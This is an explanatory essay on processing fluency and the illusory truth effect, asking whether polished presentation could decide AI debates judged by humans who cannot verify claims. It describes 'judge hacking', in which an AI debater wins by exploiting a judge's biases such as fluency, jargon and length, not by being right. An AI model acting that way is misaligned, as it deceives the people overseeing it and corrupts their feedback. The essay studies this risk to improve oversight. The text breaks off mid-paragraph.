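# Why fluency effects dominate when judges cannot verify claims themselves

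## Processing fluency, the illusory truth effect and AI debate

Processing fluency is the felt ease with which a person takes in a statement. Sharp black type is easier to read than pale grey, and a sentence is easier to read the second time. People tend to treat this ease as a sign that the statement is true. Psychologists have studied this tendency mostly through the illusory truth effect, in which people judge repeated statements truer than new ones. The effect is called illusory because repeating a statement adds no evidence that it is true.

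AI researchers care about such effects because of AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, often a human, picks the winner. Debate is meant for questions the judge usually cannot settle alone, so the judge has to rely on other cues. If judges rely largely on how smoothly the arguments read, debate rewards smooth arguments whether or not they are true.

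### How an illusory truth experiment works

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reported the first experiment of this kind. Students rated their confidence in the truth or falsity of 60 statements, all of which sounded plausible but few of which they could be expected to know the answers to. *That’s just like, your opinion, man*, a later article on repeated opinions, gives as examples the true claim that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail with him, and the false claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The students did the task again two and four weeks later. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other forty were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the statements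 that appeared only once stayed flat. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements just as it did those of true ones.

Later experiments have varied almost everything about this design except its basic structure, which *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) divides into three phases. In the exposure phase, participants read a set of statements and sometimes rate how interesting each one is. The second phase is a gap of a few minutes to several weeks. In the judgment phase, participants rate the truth of a mixed list, half old statements and half new. The truth effect is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones.

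Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) give a clean example in their preregistered study, *The Trajectory of Truth*. They first tested 240 trivia statements on 78 people and kept the 128 whose average truth ratings were closest to the middle of the scale, such as the true statement that the area between the eyebrows is called the glabella. A different group of participants then read 64 of the statements and sorted each by topic (geography, sports, language and so on), which made them read every sentence without prompting them to consider whether it was true. Immediately afterwards, they rated 16 of those statements and 16 new ones from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true").

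Statements that participants had read once before averaged 4.80, and new ones averaged 4.12. Since 4 is the midpoint, one earlier reading, done while people were thinking about something else, had moved the average rating from roughly "no idea" to a mild lean towards true. The same participants rated further old and new statements after a day, a week and a month, and the gap shrank from 0.68 of a point to 0.39, 0.27 and 0.14. Over the whole study, 85% of the 567 participants rated repeated statements higher on average, so the result does not come from a credulous minority.

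The trial run on 78 people was meant to find ambiguous claims, which a judge finds about as likely to be true as false. Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke made ambiguity an explicit condition in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), the first meta-analysis of the effect, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. They assumed that people would otherwise answer from what they know. The assumption sounds reasonable, and most researchers built it into their materials. But an experiment that uses only ambiguous claims cannot show whether they are the most affected. Testing that requires both ambiguous and unambiguous claims in the same study.

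Repetition is one of several ways to make a statement easier to process. In *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh describe others: people find statements truer in high-contrast print, find aphorisms more apt when they rhyme, and believe trivia more readily from a native speaker than from someone with a foreign accent. These are all presentation cues, features of how a claim is expressed that can vary while its content and evidence stay the same. Length, jargon and polish are also presentation cues, but they may not work by making a claim easier to process, and jargon seems to make it harder. A common explanation for why people treat ease as a sign of truth is that they learn the link from everyday life, where they encounter the true version of a fact more often than any particular false one.

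### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) provides the most comprehensive estimate of the effect, pooling 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It excluded studies that showed people a statement several times before the test, so its estimate of g = 0.37 (95% CI 0.30 to 0.44) is for a single earlier exposure.

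The number g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores (their typical spread), with a slight adjustment for small samples. A g of 0.37 therefore means that repetition raises truth ratings by a little over a third of a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though the statistical primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* points out that these cut-offs are arbitrary. If scores are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if repetition had no effect. *Investigative Interviewing Research*, an article on methods for telling liars from truth-tellers, applies the same conversion to a somewhat larger effect of 0.50 and gets 63.8%, which would be poor accuracy for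 a lie detector. Repetition reliably shifts the average rating across many people and statements, but any single rating remains hard to predict.

The earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues covered 51 studies up to 2006 and put the effect between 0.39 and roughly 0.5, depending on the method. The higher figure came from comparing old statements with new ones, the only comparison that Ye and colleagues allow, so the like-for-like estimate has fallen. Part of the drop comes from a correction for possible publication bias. Small studies of illusory truth report larger effects than big ones do, and few small studies report no effect, as one would expect if null results tended to stay unpublished. Ye and colleagues corrected for this by modelling how the effect varies with a study's imprecision and estimating what a perfectly precise study would find. They acknowledge that this method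 becomes less accurate when studies differ a great deal from one another. They also had to fill in many missing statistics, and other ways of doing so give estimates from 0.35 to 0.44. These problems don't cast doubt on the effect's existence, but they make Ye and colleagues' estimate of 0.37 less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

The effect varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.36, nearly as large as the average effect of 0.37. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one study in seven has a true effect of zero or less, while others have twice the average. Some of the variation is associated with the type of statement, what participants do when they first see it, and whether anything marks it as true or false. The average is therefore a poor guide to a setting as new as AI debate, where the judge reads connected arguments instead of single sentences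 of trivia and also reads an opponent's objections.

### Debate and consultancy

Much of AI training relies on human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people say which of a system's outputs they prefer, and training pushes the system towards outputs of that kind. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping it working when they can't. Even an expert would find it very hard to directly evaluate everything an autonomous AI agent produces, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on the design of debates. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes that people will often be unable to judge efficiently whether a superhuman system has behaved well, or even whether its justification is valid. Supervisors could avoid this difficulty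 by limiting AI systems to work that people can check themselves, but that would give up much of the reason for building more capable ones. Human judges therefore have to assess superhuman claims, which are claims whose truth an AI system can establish but an unaided human judge cannot.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a response in 2018. Two equally capable systems, usually copies of one model, take opposing answers to a question and argue for a fixed number of turns before the judge decides. When debate is used for training, the winner is rewarded, so both systems learn whatever wins. The hope is that lying is harder than telling the truth, because an equally capable opponent has a strong incentive to find the flaw and show it to the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a version with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI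 Models Do Not*, giving each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Both debaters wrote at the same time within each round, to keep judges from favouring whoever spoke second. Theorists usually envisage a more elaborate game, in which the debaters break a hard question down, step by step, into disagreements that a limited judge can resolve. The human then decides only a leaf question, a small final question such as whether one step in a long argument follows from the one before.

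To find out whether the opponent in a debate contributes anything, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues to the judge for one answer. The experimenters assign that answer so that it is right half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used three rounds in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The consultant made its case and the judge asked questions, then the consultant replied, and finally it presented its last evidence. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the three rounds. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time, however accurate they would have been alone. With no opponent, the judge's own questions are the only check on a fluent falsehood. Consultancy also resembles ordinary human feedback, in which one system makes its case and a person either approves or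 does not.

### The argument from fluency

To verify a claim, in what follows, is to settle whether it is true by one's own knowledge, reasoning or checking, without relying on how it is presented or who says it. The worry about debate then takes the form of a short argument:

1. People who cannot verify a claim lean on how easily it is processed.
2. Human judges of superhuman claims cannot verify them.
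3. The debate format does not remove this reliance.
4. So presentation will often decide such debates.

If the conclusion holds, training by debate would teach AI systems what researchers call judge hacking, which is winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

All three premises are disputed. People's average tendency to rely on ease of processing is well established but modest. Brashier and Marsh describe how people also draw on their sense of how often claims in general are true and on what they can retrieve from memory. People also sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. If that happens often, then people who can verify a claim rely on fluency too, and an expert judge would be less of a safeguard than one might think.

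It is plausible that judges cannot verify a whole superhuman answer, but much less plausible that they cannot verify the answer to a leaf question. The theory of debate depends on that difference, but it remains a theory. UK AISI lists among its assumptions that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a judge may verify the right proposition and still accept an interpretation that a debater chose for strategic reasons, because even truthful evidence has to be framed somehow.

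Experiments with human judges give mixed evidence on whether debate removes judges' reliance on fluency. An opponent evidently helps, since debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in the study by Carro and colleagues while consultancy produced no gain, and Rahman and colleagues found 70.1% accuracy after debate against 60.0% after consultancy. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) planted rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length in debates over detective stories, and these shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

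The conclusion does not follow from the three premises, because "lean on" is weaker than "decide". Presentation dominates a set of verdicts when it accounts for more of the differences between them than the truth of the claims does, so dominance depends on how much truth affects the verdicts as well as on the size of the fluency effect. If a judge would otherwise be guessing, an effect no bigger than that of a single repetition is enough for presentation to dominate, but the same effect may hardly matter when the honest debater can point to a flaw that the judge is able to see.

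## Why ease of processing is taken as a sign of truth

Psychologists agree that repetition makes statements seem truer, but they disagree about how. If ease itself persuades people, clear type, simple wording and anything else that makes reading easier should make a claim more believable. If repetition instead works by changing what people have stored in memory, the large literature on repetition is much less relevant to how people judge well-written arguments.

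### From repetition to a feeling of ease

The most popular explanation is the fluency account, which is based on the fact that people process a thing more easily the second time. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, cite an experiment in which participants pressed a button as soon as they could make out each word as it slowly emerged from a pattern that hid it. They were faster with words they had seen before. According to the fluency account, people feel this ease when they meet a statement again, and if they are trying to decide whether the statement is true, they treat the feeling as a sign that it is.

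Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that people are very sensitive to how easy their thinking feels but rather insensitive to the cause, which is why they can mistake the after-effect of an earlier reading for evidence. In one experiment, people who read exercise instructions in a difficult font expected the exercise itself to be harder. Since the feeling doesn't reveal its cause, people interpret it with whatever theory the task brings to mind. They take the ease of reading a word as a sign that they have seen it before, or that it was on the screen for a long time, depending on which they are asked about. The feeling loses its influence when people attribute it to something irrelevant.

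Fluency differs from familiarity, the sense of having met something before. Repetition usually produces both, but either can occur without the other. Reber and Unkelbach describe a memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams that used real words, pronounceable nonsense such as "hension" and unpronounceable nonsense such as "stofwus". Participants read the real words fastest but most often falsely recognised the pronounceable nonsense. An easy nonsense word is surprising in a way that an easy real word is not, and people seem to explain the surprise by assuming they have seen the word before.

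Recognition can also lead people to believe a statement more deliberately, when they remember hearing it and infer that it probably has some truth in it. Telling people that a statement is a repeat raises its ratings a little even if they never saw it before, and ease of rereading cannot explain that. But recognition doesn't explain everything. In 1992 Begg and colleagues attributed half of their statements to a man and half to a woman, and told participants that everything from one of the two was false. Participants later judged the statements from that source true more often than statements they had never seen. If they had remembered the source, they should have counted the earlier encounter against the statements. Reber and Unkelbach take the result as evidence that people relied on ease.

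### Links between concepts in memory

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, proposed a different explanation. The words of a statement call up concepts and facts in memory, called references. A statement seems true when it has many references and they fit together, and having read it before makes it seem truer by linking them. *The illusory certainty* gives an example without repetition. Someone who reads that the California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey may vaguely recall that condors are large and that California has large birds of prey. These memories fit together, though they aren't enough to verify the claim. If the sentence names the California Sparrow Hawk instead, it still calls things to mind, but they no longer fit together.

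The two accounts are compatible. As Ye and colleagues point out, well-linked concepts make a statement easier to process, so the referential theory also predicts that ease will accompany belief. The accounts differ in their other predictions. The referential theory implies that reading one statement can change belief in another that the person has never seen, and that the meaning of the earlier statement matters. The fluency account implies that ease from any source should raise belief, even if nothing in memory has changed.

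Several experiments support the referential predictions. Unkelbach and Rom found that people judged new statements truer if the statements shared references with ones they had already read. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, extended the effect to statements people could infer from earlier ones. Ye and colleagues also cite Udry and Barber's argument that a statement does not seem truer after an earlier one that connects the same concepts in a conflicting way.

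In the experiments reported in *Illusory implications*, participants read premises without being asked to consider whether they were true, for example that organisers have held the Tour de France every year since 1903. Reading a premise affected how true they later found its logical implications, such as that the race went ahead during both world wars. Premises that implied a statement was false lowered its truth ratings. Greater ease from having already read about the topic cannot explain this, because it should only have raised the ratings. The article's explanation is that people believe what they read by default, even when they are not paying attention to whether it is true. The experiments measured belief in implications, so they do not show how much of the ordinary illusory truth effect comes from ease, but they do establish that a passing exposure can change what people believe about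 the world as well as how a sentence feels.

### Ease without repetition

Changing the colour of the text is an easy way to test the fluency account's prediction, because colour affects how easily people read a statement but not the links between its concepts. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white computer screen. Half of the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often than that.

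The finding became standard evidence for the fluency account, but the effect was small. It was about 0.13 of a standard deviation, roughly a third of the 0.37 that Ye and colleagues estimate for a single repetition. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke argued in 2008 that surprise matters more than legibility itself, and reported stronger effects when an easily read statement followed a run of harder ones.

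Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce that result in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many statements in a row appeared in high or low contrast. In one condition, participants calibrated the colours first, because online experimenters cannot control people's screens. Neither contrast nor a sudden change of contrast affected truth judgments. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests that the contrast made processing easier. But reading speed is only a proxy for felt ease, so participants may not have noticed the difference. After pooling their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

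Other ways of making statements easier to process have also failed to make them seem truer. In an experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, pictures that gave no evidence for the statements but presumably made them easier to process did not affect judged truth, but the credibility of the source did. Henderson, first author on *The Trajectory of Truth*, led a preregistered attempt to replicate an earlier finding that concrete wording makes statements seem truer, and found no such effect.

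The evidence that ease matters without repetition is therefore much weaker than the evidence that repetition matters. This is a problem for the fluency account, because varying legibility was supposed to isolate ease, which the account says is why repetition works. Perhaps differences in colour change ease too little for readers to notice, or perhaps much of repetition's effect comes from memory. Either way, a clear layout may not make a claim seem as true as an earlier reading does.

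### A cue that people can learn to reverse

People who accept the fluency account disagree about why ease counts towards truth. Béna, Mierop and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Valence Matching in the Truth-by-Repetition Effect*, distinguish three versions of the account. In the ecological version, which is the common one, people learn the link between ease and truth from everyday life. In the amplification version, ease strengthens whatever judgment a person is making. In the hedonic version, ease feels pleasant and so pushes people towards pleasant answers, and "true" is a more pleasant word than "false".

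To test the role of pleasantness, Béna and colleagues had 238 people answer "true" or "false" by clicking on pictures. For some participants, a pleasant picture, such as a butterfly, meant "true" and an unpleasant one, such as a snake, meant "false". For the others, the meanings were reversed. Repetition increased "true" answers in both groups, so the truth effect occurs even when the pleasant picture means "false". Pleasantness may still contribute, since the increase was a little larger when the pleasant picture meant "true", but a Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about whether that difference was real.

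*Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) provides better evidence for learning. Participants first saw obviously true or false statements, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. One group saw all the true statements in high contrast and all the false ones in low contrast. For the other group, the contrast was reversed, so the false statements were easier to read. Everyone then judged statements of uncertain truth, such as a claim about how cactuses reproduce. The first group more often judged the easy-to-read statements true, as usual, while the second group more often judged the hard-to-read ones true.

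In a further experiment, Unkelbach trained participants with colour contrast and tested them with repeated statements. People who had learned to distrust high contrast also distrusted statements they had seen before. This suggests that ease feels much the same whether it comes from print or from memory, and that people can learn what the feeling means. A few minutes of training with obvious truths and falsehoods reversed the effect of ease, which should not have happened if ease led to belief automatically.

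Later experiments suggest that the link between repetition and truth is harder to unlearn. When psychologists used the same method to teach people directly that repeated statements were false, the participants went back to favouring them as soon as the feedback stopped. When test statements varied in both contrast and repetition, people who had learned to distrust high contrast did so, but they still judged repeated statements truer. These studies had only about fifty participants each, so they give reason for caution about the transfer Unkelbach found but do not refute it. They also suggest that people can sometimes tell one source of ease from another.

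Context can change how people interpret repetition, even without training. In the experiments reported in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, repetition made people more inclined to see statements as fake when the question was about fakeness in a particular context, but less inclined to see them as false when the question specified no context. The article argues that this fits the ecological version better than either rival.

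### When ease is a reasonable guide

If people learn the link between ease and truth from experience, relying on it might be sensible. Reber and Unkelbach defend this reliance with the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. They count a process as reliable if it does better than chance, so they argue that using fluency is justified as long as most of the statements a person has encountered are true.

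An example using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. Suppose a quiz has 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones. A player has already met 300 of the true ones but only 100 of the false ones, because people mostly tell each other things they believe, and those beliefs are more often right than wrong. Suppose 80% of the statements the player has met before feel easy to process, and so do 20% of the others, perhaps because their wording is simple.

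Of the true statements, 240 of the old ones and 140 of the new ones feel easy, which makes 380. Of the false statements, 80 old ones and 180 new ones feel easy, which makes 260. An easy statement is therefore true with a probability of 380 in 640, or 59%. Put in terms of odds, the rule is

odds after noticing the ease = odds before × (chance that a true statement feels easy ÷ chance that a false one does)

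The prior odds were even, so the odds that an easy statement is true are 0.38 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.46 to 1. A player who answers "true" to every easy statement and "false" to every hard one will be right 56% of the time. This is modestly better than guessing and takes no effort.

Ease is a sign of truth here only because the player has met 300 true statements and 100 false ones. If the player had met 200 of each, the ratio would be 1 and ease would carry no information. If most of the statements had been false, ease would be a sign of falsehood. People find true statements easier to read than false ones only when they already know which are which, so when a person cannot verify a claim, ease can be informative only because of what they have met before or who wrote the claim.

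The argument fails when the writer controls how easy a statement feels. If someone who wants to mislead the player rewrites the false statements until 380 of them feel easy, the same number as among the true ones, an easy statement is true only half the time. The player cannot notice this and still treats an easy statement as 59% likely to be true. If the writer makes 600 of the false statements easy, an easy statement is true only 39% of the time, and the player does worse than someone tossing a coin. The same rule worked well enough on ordinary talk because ordinary speakers had not been choosing their words to exploit it.

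A debate between AI systems is much closer to the rewritten quiz than to ordinary talk. At least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, and the system defending it can polish its prose as thoroughly as its opponent can. Reber and Unkelbach note in a footnote that people can adjust, as experienced readers of murder mysteries do when they learn that the obvious solution is never the right one. But mystery readers learn the solution by the end of the book, and Unkelbach's participants learned from statements whose truth they already knew. A judge of superhuman claims may never find out which of the fluent arguments was wrong. Designers could train judges on questions with known answers, but the lesson might not carry over to claims the judges can't check.

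### How much repetition can achieve

A speaker who cannot make a claim clearer can still repeat it. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) measured how the number of repetitions affects how true a statement seems. In their second experiment, participants rated how interesting they found many trivia statements, some of which appeared once and others 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

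| Earlier showings | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first showing raised the average rating by 0.62, and the next 26 together raised it by another 0.61. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings were not statistically significant. Hassan and Barber describe the pattern as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of encounters adds about the same amount. A logarithmic curve fits the ratings better than a straight line, but the later gains look smaller than such a curve would predict. If the final test counts as an encounter, the doubling from one encounter to two added 0.62, while the increase from 10 to 28, nearly one and a half doublings, added 0.09.

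The experiment had limits. Only 57 of the 151 people who agreed to take part were included in the analysis, and the first session lasted over an hour, so participants may well have been bored and inattentive. All the statements were true, although participants were unlikely to know that. The first experiment used a smaller range of repetitions and produced a similar curve, with ratings rising from 3.76 for new statements to 4.27 after one showing and 4.69 after nine.

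Hassan and Barber contrast these experiments, in which nobody was trying to persuade anyone, with a study by Koch and Zerback. Participants in that study read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit scheme said one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition made readers more inclined to believe the claim, but it also made them suspect that he was trying to persuade them. They therefore trusted him less, which lowered their belief in it again.

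## Whether uncertain claims are affected most

If people ignore fluency whenever they know the answer, as Dechêne and colleagues assumed, then fluency affects uncertain claims more than others. But fluency could also affect all claims equally and still decide more verdicts on uncertain ones, because people have less knowledge to outweigh it.

These possibilities are easy to confuse because in both cases repetition changes more answers about uncertain claims, but they have different consequences for debate. If knowledge stops fluency from affecting judgment, a judge is safe as soon as they know something relevant. If fluency always has the same influence, even a knowledgeable judge is exposed to it, and whether it changes their answer depends on how much other information they have.

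### A model of a single verdict

The log-odds of a "true" verdict are the logarithm of the probability that a person calls a claim true divided by the probability that they call it false. They are zero when both answers are equally likely, positive when "true" is more likely and negative when "false" is. The simplest model of how knowledge and fluency combine is a sum:

log-odds of a "true" verdict = what knowledge contributes + what fluency contributes

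Knowledge here means anything relevant to whether the claim is true, including remembered facts, reasoning, and evidence the judge has just read. The model does not specify the judge's mental process, such as whether the judge searches memory before or after noticing how easily a sentence reads.

Suppose fluency adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a "true" verdict, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. A claim that people would otherwise call true half the time moves from 0 to 0.4, or about 60%. A claim they would call true 5% of the time moves from −2.94 to −2.54, or about 7%, and a claim at 95% rises to about 97%. Fluency adds the same amount each time, but it changes about ten answers in a hundred for the uncertain claim and only about two in a hundred for the others. A researcher who looked only at percentages would think fluency affected uncertain claims about five times as strongly.

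A debate judge picks one of two debaters, so the useful quantity is the log-odds of picking the one who is right. Fluency adds 0.4 to these log-odds if the right side's case is easier to process, and subtracts 0.4 if the wrong side's case is. The table shows how often two judges would be correct, one whose knowledge adds 2 to the log-odds and one whose knowledge adds only 0.2.

| Contribution of knowledge | Both sides equally fluent | Wrong side more fluent | Right side more fluent |
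|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 65% |

When the wrong side is more fluent, the well-informed judge's accuracy drops from 88% to 83%, while the poorly informed judge's drops from 55% to 45%, which is worse than chance.

Suppose that the more fluent side is right in exactly half of the debates. With the well-informed judge, being right raises a debater's chance of winning by 75 percentage points, and being more fluent raises it by 8. With the poorly informed judge, being right raises it by only 10 points, and being more fluent raises it by 20. Fluency therefore affects the poorly informed judge's verdicts more than being right does, even though it contributes the same 0.4 for both judges. In this model, that happens whenever fluency contributes more than knowledge does. If fluency contributes 0.4, this includes any judge who would be right less than 60% of the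 time between equally fluent debaters, even one who does better than chance.

Fluency can dominate a judge's verdicts without making them less accurate overall. If fluency favours the right side as often as the wrong one, the poorly informed judge is still right about 55% of the time, because fluency makes about as many verdicts right as it makes wrong. Accuracy falls when fluency tends to favour the wrong side, for instance because the true answer is harder to explain. Both cases are a problem for training, because debaters trained on this judge's verdicts gain twice as much from being fluent as from being right.

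All these numbers are illustrative. They show what would follow if fluency added a constant push, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Statements that almost nobody believes

If fluency gives every statement the same push toward belief, it should raise belief even in absurd statements, at least slightly. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) predicted instead that fluency should not matter when people have strong grounds for rejecting a statement. Their first study used four absurd statements, such as "The earth is a perfect square", four obvious truths, such as that the universe has more than fifty stars, and twenty pieces of little-known trivia, half of them false. The 409 participants in the analysis rated how interesting half of the statements were, spent about two minutes answering questions about themselves and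 their mood, and then rated the accuracy of every statement from 1 to 6.

Repetition raised the ratings of both true and false trivia but had no significant effect on the absurd statements (p = 0.46) or the obvious truths (p = 0.08). The difference between its effects on known and unknown statements was highly significant. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that the illusory truth effect stops at extreme implausibility. Lesser implausibility did not prevent the effect in their later studies, where a single exposure made fake-news headlines seem more accurate even though few people believed them.

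The result for absurd statements is weaker than it looks. Each participant saw two of the four absurd statements in the first phase, so the test compared two old statements with two new ones. The ratings were also so low that a small change would have been hard to detect. In the log-odds model, a push of 0.4 raises the share of people who call a claim true from 1% to about 1.5%. A constant push would therefore produce much the same pattern, with a clear effect on trivia and no visible effect at the extremes.

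Fazio, Rand and Pennycook made this argument in 2019 with a simulation, which Aktepe and Heck (2025) restated as equations in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*. Each simulated statement has a hidden plausibility. People's impressions of it vary around that value along a bell curve, and a person answers "true" if their impression is above a fixed threshold. Repetition moves the curve upwards by the same amount for every statement. If the curve is centred on the threshold, many impressions lie just below it, and a small shift carries them over. If the statement is absurd, almost the whole curve lies far below the threshold, and the same shift carries hardly any of it across. A graph of the repetition effect against how many people believe each statement therefore has a symmetrical hump, peaking in the middle.

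They also simulated versions in which repetition had more effect on plausible, implausible or uncertain statements. Each of these moved the peak away from the middle, so they could look for such a shift in real data. In their experiment, 503 people rated how interesting 40 statements were and then judged 80 statements "true" or "not true". The statements ranged from absurd to obvious, with eight for each tenth of the range. Participants called 52% of the repeated statements true and 48% of the new ones. As expected, the effect formed a hump, peaking at statements that 53% of people called true (95% CI 49% to 59%). Since that interval includes 50%, the three researchers concluded that repetition increases belief equally at every level of plausibility.

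Aktepe and Heck found this test too weak to support the conclusion. They generated artificial data in which repetition had its largest effect on uncertain claims, and applied the same test. It detected the difference in only 12% of the datasets when the repetition effect was small, and in 39% when the effect was twice as large. They therefore fitted all four versions of the model directly to the 2019 data and compared them using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. The constant version did 56 times better than the version in which repetition affects uncertain claims most, and over a thousand times better than the other two. In a second dataset, from an experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues, it did at least a hundred times better than each of the other versions.

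These Bayes factors depend on what the analyst assumes beforehand about the size of the repetition effect. Aktepe and Heck had adjusted those assumptions so that all four versions implied the same average effect. When they gave every version identical assumptions, the 2019 data no longer clearly favoured a constant push over one that peaks for uncertain claims, with Bayes factors from 0.4 to 1.8, where 1 favours neither. The adjustment seems sensible, because identical assumptions imply a different average effect in each version. Nadarevic and colleagues' data favoured the constant push with or without the adjustment. A constant push is therefore the best-supported version, but the evidence against a somewhat larger push for uncertain claims depends heavily on one experiment.

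For a claim that people would otherwise judge "true" 50% of the time, Aktepe and Heck's fitted models imply that repetition raises that share to about 55% in the 2019 data and about 63% in Nadarevic and colleagues' data. These are increases of roughly 0.2 and 0.5 in log-odds, so the illustrative 0.4 lies between the two estimates.

### Why the choice of scale matters

Aktepe and Heck found that repetition shifts answers by a constant amount along a bell curve (the probit scale), but this shift is not quite constant in log-odds. In the 2019 data, the estimated shift multiplies the odds of a "true" answer by about 1.24 for a claim that had a 50% chance of that answer before the shift, and by about 1.33 for a claim that had a 5% chance. Repetition therefore affects uncertain claims much more than others in percentage points, equally on the probit scale and slightly less in log-odds. Aktepe and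 Heck point out that researchers cannot test the exact shape of the curve that links hidden plausibility to answers, so no experiment can establish which scale is right.

Whether fluency has a larger effect on uncertain claims depends on the scale used to measure it. The number of verdicts it changes can be counted without choosing a scale, and that number matters for a debater in training, who is rewarded for winning. In both datasets, the share of "true" answers changed most when it was around 50%. Dechêne and colleagues were therefore right about where researchers would see the biggest effects, but probably wrong that knowledge makes people ignore fluency.

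A more sensitive measure should detect the effect of repetition on absurd claims too. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used the 16 least believed statements from the 2019 experiment, including "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" and a claim that Benjamin Franklin lived for 150 years. In their study, 232 people rated how interesting eight of the statements were, five times each, and then rated the truth of all 16 on a scale from −50 ("definitely false") to +50 ("definitely true").

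The repeated statements averaged −41.21 and the new ones −43.57. After five showings, absurd claims seemed very slightly less false (d = 0.28, 95% CI 0.15 to 0.40), but still far from believable. If one reads the scale as running from 0% to 100% belief, the averages were 8.8% for repeated statements and 6.4% for new ones, a gap of about 0.34 in log-odds. This conversion is rough because participants were not giving probabilities. Lacassagne and colleagues note that they changed both the number of repetitions and the scale, so they cannot tell which change revealed an effect that Pennycook and colleagues had missed.

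Only 53% of participants rated the repeated statements higher, compared with 85% in Henderson and colleagues' study of ambiguous trivia. Another 19% showed no difference, but they had rated almost every statement "definitely false", which left no room for one. The remaining 28% rated the repeated statements lower. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some of them may have learned to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, but the evidence is thin. The average effect in this group was significantly below zero, but the researchers had selected the group for having negative effects, so that result was almost guaranteed. With only eight statements of each kind, chance alone would give some people a negative score.

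### Trivia, headlines and opinions

Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis provides another way to check whether uncertain claims are more affected. It sorts the results of many studies by the type of statement and by whether the statement was true.

| Statements | g | 95% CI | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
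| True | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
| Unverifiable | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.49 | 12 |

Repetition affected ratings of headlines less than half as much as ratings of trivia, and the difference remained significant (p = 0.038) after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies. One of their explanations is that researchers choose trivia to be ambiguous, but often choose headlines because they have circulated on social media, whether or not people find them plausible. If so, headlines may start further from the middle of the rating scale, where the same influence changes ratings less. Ye and colleagues also suggest that readers may be more careful with anything that looks like a social media post, which would reduce the influence of repetition.

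Two studies on conspiracy theories show how to separate these explanations. In Béna, Rihet and colleagues (2023), *Repetition could increase the perceived truth of conspiracy theories*, the effect of repetition was about four times larger for trivia than for conspiracy theories, but participants already found the conspiracy theories less plausible. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, repeated the experiment with statements matched for plausibility. For example, they paired the claim that vaccines contain tiny devices for mind control experiments with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land. Earlier groups of participants had rated these 1.62 and 1.65 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6.

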